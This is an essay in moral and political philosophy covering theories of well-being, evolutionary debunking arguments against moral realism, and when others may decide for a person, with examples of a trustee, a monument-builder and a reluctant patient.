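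Suppose a man spends his life counting blades of grass, enjoys his days and regrets nothing. Many people will feel that he is wasting his life, and a value-based philosopher who agrees has to say what makes it worse *for him*. The later Singer can fault this life only by saying that another might give him more pleasure. Raz can say that counting grass isn't a worthwhile goal, so succeeding at it adds nothing to the man's life beyond the enjoyment. But because Raz also thinks that goals must be a person's own, he can't say that friendship or mathematical research would benefit the man much, given the goals he has now.

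An objective list theorist can say that the man is missing friendship and that this is bad for him whether he cares or not. But that is hard to believe if, like the hermit, he has tried company and sees nothing in it. We can pity him for being unable to enjoy what we enjoy, but he could pity us for the same reason.

The value-based view looks stronger if we consider someone who has no preferences about the matter yet. Suppose parents could choose whether their newborn daughter will grow up to love counting grass or to love botany. Either way she will be equally content, get what she wants equally often, and be glad of their choice. Most parents would choose botany, and would say they chose it for her sake. Her preferences can't explain why botany would be better for her, since by assumption they would be equally satisfied in both lives.

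A preference theorist can reply that the parents aren't really imagining two equally happy lives. They may be picturing a lonely woman who gets bored, or just want a daughter they can talk to. Street's warning about Tuesdays also applies here, and some people may no longer favour botany after setting these thoughts aside. Those who still do must say what botany offers that counting doesn't. They might answer that a botanist comes to understand how living things work. But if someone asks why this is good for a woman who would have been just as happy without it, they may have nothing to add except that understanding is worth having.

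## Whether objective values exist and can be known

The parents who would choose botany over counting grass say that understanding is worth having. A realist thinks this could be true regardless of what anyone believes or wants, and that careful thought could show that it is. Critics ask what would make such a claim true and how people could find out. They raise the same doubts about the claim that pain is bad. If nothing is good or bad independently of people's attitudes, the later Singer is mistaken about why Tom needs treatment, even if he is right that the trustee should pay for it.

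### Mackie's two arguments

J. L. Mackie (1977), in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, denied that there are objective values. He agreed with realists that someone who calls cruelty wrong is trying to state a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, but he thought that all such statements are false, much as all claims about the powers of witches are false.

One of Mackie's arguments starts from moral disagreement. Scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence, but he thought that people disagree about monogamy because they live differently. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If there were a moral truth about marriage for people to perceive, it would be odd for their perceptions to follow local custom so closely.

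Realists answer that many moral disagreements are really about something else. In *Intuitionism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, July 2026), Bedke gives the example of two people who may agree that pain is bad but disagree about boiling lobsters alive because only one of them thinks lobsters feel pain. Other people agree about what matters but disagree about how much it matters. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Two people can both think the five lives count in favour of pushing him and his death counts against it, and still reach opposite verdicts.

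These replies work less well for disagreements among philosophers. Ross thought it self-evident that a promise gives us a reason to keep it, apart from any good that keeping it would do. Sidgwick fully understood this idea and disagreed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke allowed that stupidity or corruption could make people doubt self-evident truths, but nobody could accuse Sidgwick of either. As Bedke acknowledges, if understanding such a principle were enough to justify believing it, we would expect people who have thought hard about it to agree.

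Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares someone who relies on a disputed moral intuition to someone who reads one thermometer from a box of a hundred, knowing that some are faulty. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because we don't always stop trusting our eyes when other people say that something looks different to them. How much disagreement should worry us seems to depend on the claim. People disagree deeply about promises and marriage, but very little about whether agony is bad for the person in it. Mackie's argument from disagreement is therefore weakest against claims about agony, where Nagel and the later Singer most need realism to be true.

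Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be very strange. Plato thought that anyone who knew the Good would be moved to pursue it, and Mackie thought an objective value would have to be like that. Nothing else we know of directs action by itself, and we would need a special faculty to detect something that did. Mackie also found it mysterious how an act's wrongness could be connected to its ordinary features. We say that an act is wrong *because* it inflicts pain for fun, but he asked what in the world this "because" refers to.

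Raz and Nagel don't have to accept Plato's picture, since they can deny that objective reasons have any power over the will. But they are still left with facts that count in favour of an action regardless of what we want, and Mackie would still find such facts strange.

A common reply to Mackie is that reasons for belief would be just as strange as objective values. If a detective finds her brother's fingerprints on a safe, she has a reason to believe he touched it, even though she doesn't want to believe it. If facts can't give us reasons that are independent of what we want, then evidence can't either, and nobody has any reason to believe Mackie's conclusion.

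Mackie's defenders can say that the fingerprints only make it probable that the brother touched the safe, and that probability isn't strange. But then they can't add that the detective *ought* to believe it. They might instead say that anyone who forms beliefs is trying to get at the truth, so reasons for belief depend on an aim. That is more plausible, but someone with no interest in the truth about her brother still seems to be making a mistake if she ignores the fingerprints. The comparison shows that the strangeness of objective reasons for action is a poor ground for rejecting them unless we are also ready to change how we think about evidence, though it doesn't prove that such reasons exist.

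### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even if objective values exist, our beliefs about them might have nothing to do with what they are. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this worry from the theory of evolution. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If there are truths about value that are independent of all our attitudes, then either this influence is unrelated to those truths or it led us towards them.
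3. If it is unrelated to them, most of our beliefs about value are probably wrong, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they were right.
4. If it led us towards them, this must be because grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce. But there is a better scientific explanation of what we value.
5. So realists must accept either that we are probably wrong about most values or an explanation that is bad science.

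In support of the first step, Street points out that nearly everyone thinks they have reason to stay alive, to look after their children and to return favours. Creatures that took a threat to their survival as a reason to welcome it would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than beliefs about right and wrong, and that these tendencies later shaped what people believed. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's young was called for, and our considered morality would probably be different too.

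Street admits this account is partly speculative, and some philosophers have argued that the biological details hardly matter to her conclusion. In *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, Hopster (2018) disagrees because he thinks the argument needs substantive claims about how moral judgments evolved.

On the first option, Street compares us to people who set out for Bermuda but let the wind and tides steer the boat, so that they could get there only by luck. A realist may reply that people can think about their inherited values and correct them. Street answers that we can test a value only against our other values. If evolution distorted nearly all of them, we would be testing distorted values against other distorted values.

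The other option looks more promising for realists. Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street asks how this ability would have helped them. An animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator because either could kill it, but a truth about what is worth doing can't harm it in this way. She thinks parents who believed they should care for their children had more surviving children simply because they cared for them, whether or not the belief was true.

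This explanation does not require independent truths about value. It also accounts for tendencies that many of us now think mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that this widespread tendency exists because outsiders matter less.

Realists who identify goodness with some natural property, such as health, seem better placed, because animals can benefit from detecting such a property. But Street thinks these realists must still explain how we came to be right about *which* natural property goodness is, if the answer doesn't depend on our attitudes.

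On Street's constructivist view, our reasons depend on what we value, so she doesn't conclude that nothing matters. It is no coincidence, on this view, that beings who evolved to love their children have reason to care for them. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, describes a common response to her, that it would be "crazy talk" to make reasons for belief depend on our attitudes too. In later work Street accepts that they do, which makes her position more consistent but harder to believe.

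Her argument also leaves open exactly what is wrong with a belief that evolution has influenced. Bedke distinguishes several complaints. The belief might be unlikely to be true, we might easily have been wrong, or the facts it is about might play no part in explaining why we hold it. The last complaint would rule out too much if it applied to every belief about facts that have no effects, because numbers have no effects either, yet we know a good deal of arithmetic.

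### Nagel's answer

In his 1970s essay *Ethics without Biology*, Nagel compared ethics to mathematics. Biology may help explain why humans can do mathematics, but we have to follow a proof to find out whether it works. He thought that ethics similarly has its own methods of criticism and justification, which biology can't replace. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a related point. If people sometimes believe that something is wrong because they have recognised a good reason to think so, an explanation of moral beliefs that mentions only genes and upbringing is incomplete.

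Street can reply that this assumes we do recognise such reasons. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect. Natural selection would favour accurate counting, because an animal that counted three lions where there were four might be eaten, but someone who is wrong about the value of loyalty faces no similar danger. Realists do better to appeal to advanced mathematics, which our ancestors did not need to survive. People can understand it because they have general powers of reasoning, which might also help them understand value.

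In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel came to agree with Street that realism about value conflicts with the standard Darwinian explanation of our moral judgments. But he thought realism was true, so he rejected the explanation. *The Peculiar Flavor of Nagel's Metaethics* (Reitsma 2014) quotes his suggestion that the universe has a "cosmic predisposition" to form life, consciousness and value. Nagel doesn't mean that a god planned this, and he often describes his proposals as speculative.

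It can be reasonable to reject an argument because its conclusion is harder to believe than its premises. Most people are more certain that torture is bad than they are of any theory about early human beings. But they could keep both the badness of torture and the biology by giving up realism, as Street recommends. To justify Nagel's choice, we would have to be surer that torture is bad *independently of all attitudes* than we are of the biology, and people have much less reason to be certain of this philosophical claim about independence. There is also no independent evidence for a cosmic predisposition. The comparison with mathematics is the better part of Nagel's answer, and it doesn't require him to revise biology.

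### Using evolution to defend benevolence

Singer and de Lazari-Radek try to use Street's argument to support their own view. They reply that evolution hasn't influenced all our moral beliefs equally. We would expect natural selection to favour concern for ourselves, our families and people who might return our help. It would be much less likely to favour Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, which tells us to count a distant stranger's good as much as our own.

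In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that we can rely on an intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if there is no plausible explanation of it that is independent of its truth. They think benevolence passes all three tests. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, but it also let them grasp truths that did not help them reproduce. Egoism and special concern for one's own family fail the third test, because evolution explains why people find them attractive.

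Arguments of this kind can't show that a belief is false. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), a paper about the values of machines, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which someone learns that a pill made him believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. He should no longer trust the belief, but it may still be true, and in fact one species of baobab is native there. So an evolutionary explanation of egoism could at most remove the support that egoism gets from seeming obvious.

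It isn't clear that an evolutionary explanation undermines egoism. Crisp argues that natural selection would favour people who cared most about themselves but also about their relatives, rather than pure egoists or purely benevolent people. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, adds that a thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so evolution may better explain why most people *reject* egoism. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also thinks that evolutionary arguments can't defeat egoism and spare utilitarianism.

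Belief in universal benevolence may have such an explanation too. A doctoral thesis by Cofnas (2020) includes a chapter on how people might have come to hold this belief even if it isn't true. The explanation could be cultural rather than genetic. For example, a religion that preached concern for strangers might win more converts than one that didn't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions all taught something like benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base what we owe others on roles and reciprocity, and that many also approve of some self-love.

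Singer had earlier used evidence from brain scans in a similar way. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that people who refused to push the large man in front of the trolley showed more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Greene and Singer concluded that such refusals are less trustworthy, partly because they depend on whether one kills by pushing someone or by pulling a switch, which they think makes no moral difference. Bedke notes that brain scans cannot show that this difference is morally irrelevant. We need a moral intuition to decide that, so the argument relies on some intuitions to discredit others.

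### Whether the badness of pain survives

To apply the axiom of benevolence, the later Singer also needs to believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Kahane objects that evolution explains these beliefs better than it explains almost any others. He quotes Street's remark that a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have poor reproductive prospects. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, we should stop trusting our belief that pain is bad. The axiom of benevolence would still hold, but it would give us no reason to relieve anyone's suffering.

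De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that if evolution explained every theory of well-being equally well, we would have to choose between them using whatever other reasons we had. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, and then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't go back to their old argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great at all. Kahane also denies that evolution explains every theory of well-being equally well. It is much harder to explain by natural selection why anyone would think that the best life consists in celibate contemplation, so that view might survive when hedonism doesn't.

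Singer could say that reason confirms the belief about pain that evolution gave us, but a parent can say the same about her special duty to her children. He could also start by assuming that pain is bad. Injuries tend to hurt, and avoiding them helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection would have led them to a true belief about pain without their having to detect that it was true. Kahane doesn't decide whether this assumption is fair, but he says that if it is, the parent may assume that her duty is real and explain in a similar way how she came to know about it. So the evolutionary argument either discredits the belief that pain is bad or fails to discredit partiality.

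Another defense of the claim that pain is bad relies on Parfit's view that a sensation is bad only because we dislike it. Natural selection made us dislike burns. If it had made us dislike warm baths instead, warm baths would have been bad for us. On this view, it is no coincidence that the sensations we think are bad really are bad, because our dislike helps to make them so. The principle that it is bad to feel something one intensely dislikes is still objective, and a realist can say that it holds whether or not anyone believes it.

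This seems a good answer to the charge of coincidence, though Street wouldn't call the result fully realist, since she counts dislikes among our evaluative attitudes. It also concedes a lot to preference-based accounts of a person's good, and it doesn't help Singer argue against partiality. A parent can say that natural selection made her love her children, and that loving someone gives her a special reason to care for them. If she had evolved to love her neighbour's children instead, she would have had that reason to care for those children.

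Kahane's objection therefore succeeds against Singer's use of evolution, though it doesn't show that pain isn't bad or that benevolence is false. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) argued that philosophers can't use evolution against particular moral beliefs without facing Street's broader challenge. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) points out that if critics like Kahane are right, such arguments have no place in debates about what we ought to do. Singer might do better to rely on the arguments against egoism that don't mention evolution. Kahane reports that Singer once told him he would be inclined to give up realism if he couldn't answer the evolutionary argument against it. But Kahane doubts that strict impartiality would survive without realism, because if moral truth depended on our attitudes, it would presumably reflect how much more most people care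 about their own families.

### What surveys show

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, David Bourget and David Chalmers (2023) report their 2020 survey, run through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 took part, though not all answered every question. Moral realism was accepted or leaned towards by 62 per cent, and anti-realism by 26 per cent. In a 2009 survey, the figures were 56 and 28 per cent. On well-being, roughly 53 per cent in 2020 favoured an objective list, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires and 13 per cent hedonism or a similar view. The later Singer, a realist and a hedonist, is therefore in the majority on realism but in a small minority on well-being.

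These figures are evidence of what philosophers find convincing, but they are hard to interpret. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and people who doubt that there are moral truths may be less likely to become moral philosophers. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "moral realism" meant. Street classes Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist because it makes that good depend on what the person would want if fully informed, but a respondent with a similar view of morality might well have chosen realism. If Street is right about evolution, it has also influenced philosophers' intuitions as much as anyone else's.

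Studies of whether ordinary people think morality is objective have had mixed results. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-ethics*, told participants that someone disagreed with them and asked whether that person must be mistaken. On the whole, people treated their moral beliefs as almost as objective as scientific facts and much more objective than matters of taste. But their answers varied considerably by issue, and they were far less inclined to say there was a correct answer about abortion than about robbery. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, found that students became less willing to say that one side must be wrong when the two sides came from different cultures, and less willing still when one side was an alien with very different values. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright gave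 participants fuller descriptions of the possible views, and most denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues.

Studies of whether people treat moral claims as objective are hard to interpret, partly because someone who says that neither side of a moral disagreement need be mistaken may mean that there is no truth to be mistaken about, or just that the question is hard. Even a perfect study would show only what people assume when they make moral claims. Mackie believed that they assume values are objective and are wrong to do so. If people turned out not to assume this, his argument that ordinary moral judgments are all false would lose a premise, but that wouldn't show that objective values exist.

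Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when people who are as well informed and careful disagree with them and they have no good reason to think themselves the better judges, even if their own view still seems true to them. Philosophers disagree widely about realism, so it is reasonable to suspend judgment about it. The trustee need not suspend judgment about whether Tom's pain gives him a reason to help, because realists and most of their opponents agree that it does and disagree only about what makes this true.

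## What people can claim from others, and who may decide for them

People could settle every dispute about what is good for Tom and still not know how much he can demand from others, or what anyone may do if he refuses their help.

### The monument and the meal

Almost any theory of right and wrong needs a standard for comparing what different people stand to gain or lose. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls such a standard subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it doesn't. He thinks subjective standards get the urgency of some claims badly wrong. In his example, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this gives the man as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help getting enough to eat.

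The man in Scanlon's example wants to build a monument more than he wants to eat, but he has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to food. He needn't have made any mistake. He may know exactly what hunger is like, and the monument may even be worth building. Nagel says something similar about a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, though Scanlon compares two claims made by the same person. Rawls argues that wanting something badly doesn't show that justice requires you to have it, just as believing something firmly doesn't show that it is true.

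A preference theorist can reply that the man's choice shows only that he wants the monument more than he wants food. If he cares very little about food, an ordinary hungry person may want dinner more than he wants the monument. So we have to suppose that he wants the monument more than his hungry neighbour wants to eat, and that there is only enough money to help one of them. Anyone who goes only by the strength of people's preferences must then pay for the monument, but most of us would buy the meal. We might do so partly because hunger is easier to check than a claim to want something desperately. But I doubt that many people would change their minds if a machine could measure desires exactly.

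Scanlon says that we appear to use objective standards, but that our reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and may be circular. For example, we might say that food supports a stronger claim than a monument does because food is more important. This explanation is circular if "more important" just means that people have stronger claims to it.

### Expensive tastes

Ronald Dworkin found a related problem in the idea that a fair society would satisfy everyone's preferences equally. In *What Is Equality?* (1981) he imagines a society that has achieved this, where a man named Louis then sets out to acquire a taste for plovers' eggs and old claret. Once he has it, he will be less satisfied than everyone else unless he gets a larger income, which would have to come out of other people's. Dworkin thinks Louis has no claim to the extra income. Jude, by contrast, has simple wants and needs very little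 money to satisfy them. A society that cared only about equal satisfaction would leave him with much less money than his neighbours, which Dworkin thinks would be unfair. He concludes that people should have equal shares of resources, and should consider how much their aims would leave for others when deciding what to pursue.

A preference theorist may answer that Louis has no complaint because he acquired his taste on purpose, but this answer doesn't cover tastes that people never chose. The philosopher G. A. Cohen describes Paul, who loves photography and hates fishing, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography isn't, so Paul has a duller life through no fault of his own. Cohen thinks a society committed to equality should subsidise Paul's camera. Dworkin would help people with cravings they wish they didn't have. But Paul is glad to love photography, and Dworkin finds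 it odd for him to treat his own enthusiasm as a handicap.

Neither of them thinks the strength of Paul's desire determines whether others should subsidize his interest. Cohen would help Paul because Paul is unlucky. If Paul had cultivated the interest to qualify for a subsidy, Cohen would no longer want to pay for it, even if it were just as strong.

Dworkin, like Harsanyi, objects to counting external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he imagines a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some citizens who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, and others want it because they think plays are immoral. Counting the first group's preferences gives swimmers extra weight, and counting the second group's makes theatregoers lose out because other people look down on how they live. Dworkin thinks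 a government that allows this fails to treat people as equals.

Leaving out such preferences doesn't answer Scanlon's example, because the man wants to build the monument himself. To explain why his claim is weak, we need to say something about the monument or about food.

### Whether a list of needs is neutral

A better reply for the preference theorist is that any official list of needs also imposes somebody's values. A committee that ranks diet above worship has taken sides against the man with the monument, who thinks honouring his god matters far more than his health. He might fairly ask why he should pay taxes for other people's food when nobody will help him with what he cares about most. If everyone's preferences count, he can at least say for himself what matters to him.

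However, counting preferences is not neutral either. Nagel (1987) points out in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* that treating the satisfaction of every preference as valuable is itself a particular view of the good, which many people can reasonably reject. If someone asks them how they would like it if they were prevented from doing what they want, they can answer that it depends on what they want and why. The man who wants to build the monument might agree. He presumably thinks that people should help him because his god deserves honour, and he might be offended to hear that his project counts for no more than an equally strong wish for a monument to a football team.

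A list of needs is easier to defend if it leaves people free to reject what it offers. Food, health and money are useful to people with very different aims, including a man who wants to build a monument. Scanlon considers whether people might construct an objective standard for moral argument, choosing the best one that those with different preferences can all accept. This would avoid the circle, since food would be urgent because people who disagree about religion can agree that food is important. The list also wouldn't have to be a complete account of what makes a life go well. The man could accept that his neighbours owe him food and not a monument, even if he doesn't accept that food matters more.

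A list will still suit some people better than others, and those who want unusual things have reason to argue about what is on it. That is a reason to listen to them when drawing up the list, but it doesn't show that whoever wants something most should get it.

If his neighbours give him money for food and he spends it on stone, they may be annoyed, and next time they might give him food instead. It is much less clear that they are entitled to make him eat it.

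### From "good for you" to "I may make you"

Suppose exercise would be good for Maya and her neighbour knows it. He might reason as follows:

1. Running every morning would be good for Maya.
2. So there is a reason for her to run, and a reason for others to help her do so.
3. So I may make her run.

On a value-based account, the step from the first claim to the second is reasonable, but the step to the third isn't, because there can be a reason to bring something about and a stronger reason not to use force to do it. Even if somebody may make Maya run, it needn't be her neighbour. If she were in the army, her sergeant would be entitled to order her out of bed at six, but her neighbour wouldn't, however much he knew about her heart.

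Value-based and informed-preference accounts both need a further step to justify this sort of meddling, though people sometimes object that value-based accounts would license it. A neighbour who thinks Maya would want to run if she were fully informed is no more entitled to drag her out of bed than one who believes in objective goods.

Philosophers who judge acts only by their results can also deny that the third claim follows from the first, since force makes people resentful and those who use it are often wrong about what is good for others. But these reasons depend on the facts. If the neighbour had a harmless way to trick Maya into running every day for the rest of her life, the later Singer would have little reason to object. Anyone who thinks Maya would still have a complaint needs to explain why the decision was hers.

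### Raz on when to do as one is told

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that authorities serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that this person would better comply with the reasons that apply to her anyway if she accepted the authority's directives as binding.

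Raz calls the reasons that authorities give *pre-emptive*, meaning that they replace at least some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh for herself. For example, a hiker crossing a glacier with a guide already has good reason to avoid crevasses, and she would avoid them more reliably by following his instructions than by trusting her own eyes. If he tells her to keep left, she shouldn't weigh his instruction against her impression that the snow on the right is firmer, because she would then be relying on the poor judgment she hired him to replace.

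Raz adds an *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters where it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. On a glacier, getting the right answer is clearly better. But suppose the guide is also an excellent judge of character and could choose a better husband for the hiker than she would choose herself. She may be wise to ask his opinion, but he has no authority over whom she marries, because making that choice herself is more important than making the best choice. So, on Raz's view, knowing what is good for someone is never enough to give a person authority over them.

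Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that helping people comply better with reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over them. Suppose an accountant would manage your savings far better than you do. It would be sensible to follow her advice to the letter. But if you spend the money on a holiday, you haven't wronged her, and she can't demand an explanation as a court could if you ignored its order. Darwall ties authority to accountability, and the accountant's skill doesn't make you accountable to her.

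Raz has replied that he never meant the thesis to be sufficient by itself. The independence condition might also deal with some of these cases, since people should often decide for themselves how to spend their own money, but it doesn't seem to deal with all of them. Even when investing wisely matters much more than choosing your own investments, the accountant can't issue orders unless you, or perhaps the law, have given her that power. Darwall seems right about this. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* similarly argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of whether political authorities are legitimate.

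Robert Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, objected to all authority. Gur (2024) explains in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* that Wolff thought authority was incompatible with moral autonomy. The service conception gives Raz an answer, because a hiker who decides to trust a guide on a glacier is using her own judgment. This is persuasive for the hiker, who can see why she needs the guide, but less so for someone who would do better to obey and can't see why even after careful thought.

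### Choosing among things worth choosing

The strength of the independence condition depends on the case for letting people decide for themselves. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz argues that being the author of one's own life is a large part of living well, at least in societies like ours. Being left alone is not enough for this. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, but with only trivial choices, such as when to eat or whether to scratch his left ear. He also imagines a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that she can never think about anything except escaping it. Raz thinks that neither has an autonomous life.

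Raz also thinks that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. A man who freely chooses to spend his life cheating pensioners is no better than one who drifts into it, and the choice may make him worse. Raz would still allow coercion mainly to prevent harm, including harm to people's autonomy. Banning a worthless way of life might remove nothing of value in itself, but sending someone to prison for it takes away nearly all his good options along with the bad one. But he sees nothing wrong with a government subsidising good things, such as museums, so that more people can choose them.

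This explains why a value-based philosopher can care a great deal about choice, but the protection it gives to bad choices is less secure than many liberals would like. Raz's argument about prison doesn't apply to a tax, or a quiet change in what shops stock, that removes a single worthless option and leaves everything else alone. He could say that people lose something when others manipulate them, even if all their remaining options are good. That seems true, but it is hard to explain the loss by the value of the options. It is more natural to say that others had no right to manipulate them.

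### Nagel on the use of force

Political philosophers call Raz's approach perfectionist. As *Toleration and the character of pluralism* explains, he justifies political principles by values he takes to be true, regardless of what we can expect of the people who have to live under those principles. In his 1987 essay, Nagel asks whether something more is needed when the state forces people to do things.

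Nagel sees a big difference between benefiting people and coercing them. He thinks people may give others what they themselves consider good, as long as it does the recipients no harm by their own standards. Nagel says that if someone wants to pray for his soul, he can't really complain that he would rather have a subscription to *Playboy*. The difficulty arises when the same person wants to force him to attend church or help pay for it.

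Some coercion is easy to justify, such as coercion that prevents robbery and murder, because nearly everyone wants that protection. Nagel would also want others to stop him from drinking lye during a psychotic episode, and no value that he recognises counts against stopping him. He extends this view to people who are seriously demented or radically misinformed about what they are doing.

It is harder to say whether doctors may force treatment on a Christian Scientist who refuses medicine for a treatable illness. Nagel thinks Christian Science is false and would still be false if he came to believe it. So when he asks whether he would want doctors to treat him by force if he were a believer, the medical reasons seem strong. But he also doesn't want other people to override his religious beliefs, whatever they turn out to be. The question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"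 doesn't help until we know whether "that" means giving someone the medicine they need or overriding their religious beliefs.

Nagel gives the example of a Catholic who wants to restrict Protestant worship. Given his beliefs, the Catholic could truthfully describe the policy as saving Protestants from damnation. He could also describe it as stopping them from practising their religion, or simply as stopping them from doing something they want to do. Nagel chooses the second description, which both sides can accept as true and recognise as important. Relying on the first would give Protestants too little authority over what others may require of them, while relying on the third would give preferences too much authority by treating every want as a claim on others.

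The Catholic will ask why he shouldn't appeal to the truth. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought that the only way to stop him was to deny that anyone can have justified religious beliefs. Nagel wanted to give believers themselves a reason for tolerance, so he proposed *epistemological restraint*. The Catholic may go on believing that his faith is true, and may be reasonable to do so. But when he argues for using force, he should treat it merely as something he believes, unless he can justify it from a standpoint that doesn't already assume it. Nagel suggests two tests:

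- He must be able to give others the basis of his belief, so that they have what he has and can judge for themselves. People can share evidence and arguments in this way, but not a personal revelation.
- If others are wrong to disagree, there should probably be some explanation of their error besides the fact that they don't believe the truth.

Nagel thinks a majority may decide an issue such as welfare payments, where people can argue on common ground even if they never reach the same view. He would extend restraint beyond religion to abortion, sexual conduct and killing animals for food, where he thinks arguments end in a clash of personal moral convictions. He excludes nuclear deterrence because a state can't leave each citizen to decide whether the army has nuclear weapons. He admits that the line is vague.

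Nagel later gave up this argument. Price (2000), in *Epistemological Restraint—Revisited*, says he did so partly because it presupposes an asymmetry between what justifies a belief for the person who holds it and what justifies it for others. Raz was one of his critics. It is hard to see why grounds good enough for the Catholic to stake his soul on should not count as grounds in public. Price defends the asymmetry. Leland and van Wietmarschen, in *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification*, argue that restraint requires something more demanding. Each citizen must believe that the best reasoners disagree about the matters she keeps out of political argument. Many devout people don't believe this about their faith, so it becomes harder to give them a reason for tolerance, as Nagel hoped to do.

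Nagel kept the idea that governments must justify themselves to the people they coerce. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), which reworks part of the essay, he holds that a system is legitimate if nobody could reasonably reject it. The London Review of Books quotes his two grounds for reasonable rejection. The system might leave someone too badly off compared with others, or it might demand too great a sacrifice of his interests or commitments compared with some feasible alternative. A Christian Scientist could object to compulsory treatment on the second ground, and nobody would have to decide how well justified her faith is. This version seems stronger to me, though people will disagree about what counts as too badly off or too great a sacrifice.

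### Darwall on respecting what people want

Darwall once agreed with Raz that a person's wants add no reasons of their own. In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* (2003), he explains why he changed his mind.

Darwall begins by comparing wants with beliefs. If you believe that a shop closes on Mondays but can't remember why, your belief is some evidence that it does, provided you are usually right about such things. But if you never had any reason to believe it, your belief is no evidence. A want whose reasons you have forgotten can be evidence in the same way. Darwall thinks wants can do more than provide evidence, because the standpoint from which someone acts is both her view of how things are and the position from which she leads her life.

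When a one-year-old refuses her vegetables, her parents can reasonably give the refusal no weight of its own. If they are still trying to make her eat broccoli when she is middle-aged, her not wanting it is a reason for them to stop. Darwall thinks it is a reason for her too, and that she might fail to respect herself as their equal if she simply gave in. She now has the standing to decide for herself, even though broccoli is no worse for her than it was when she was one and her distaste for it may be just as groundless.

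Darwall says that giving weight to a person's wants concedes nothing to Humeans, because her wants matter on account of her dignity as a person, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A preference can therefore have authority without being a source of value. A follower of Raz could accept much of this, since Raz exempts the value of people from his claim that values depend on practices, and respecting a person's choices is one way to respond to that value.

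But it isn't clear that respect is for wants as such. Suppose the daughter still hates broccoli but has decided to eat it for her health. Her parents wouldn't show her much respect by hiding the broccoli because she doesn't want it; they should go by her decision. Darwall mentions a person's will and values along with her desires, and her will seems to matter most when they conflict. Respect also supports some claims better than others. The daughter is asking her parents only to leave her alone. The man with the monument can ask the same of anyone who tries to stop him building it, but he would need a further argument to show that others must supply the stone.

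### Tom and Rosa

If Tom had no money and asked strangers for help, he would have a much stronger claim to the treatment than to the stamps, even though he wants the stamps more. But the trustee already holds the money for Tom's benefit, and nobody else loses if it is spent on something less urgent. As long as Tom is the only beneficiary, the main question is who decides how to spend it.

The trustee may not have doctors treat Tom by force if Tom understands his illness and refuses. On Raz's view, a doctor who knows which drug works is much like the guide on the glacier, but it is plausibly up to Tom whether to be treated at all. The daughter in Darwall's example has the same standing to refuse medicine as broccoli. If Tom wrongly thinks he is incurable, Nagel might count him as radically misinformed, but the trustee should tell him the truth before considering anything more drastic.

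Whether the trustee must buy the stamps depends on the terms of the trust. If they tell him to follow Tom's instructions, he should buy them once he is satisfied that Tom knows what he is giving up. If they leave spending to his judgment, he may decline and keep the money in case Tom changes his mind. Declining forces nothing on Tom, but the trustee has less freedom than Nagel allows private benefactors, because the money isn't his. He shouldn't, for instance, withhold Tom's rent to wear down his resistance to the doctor.

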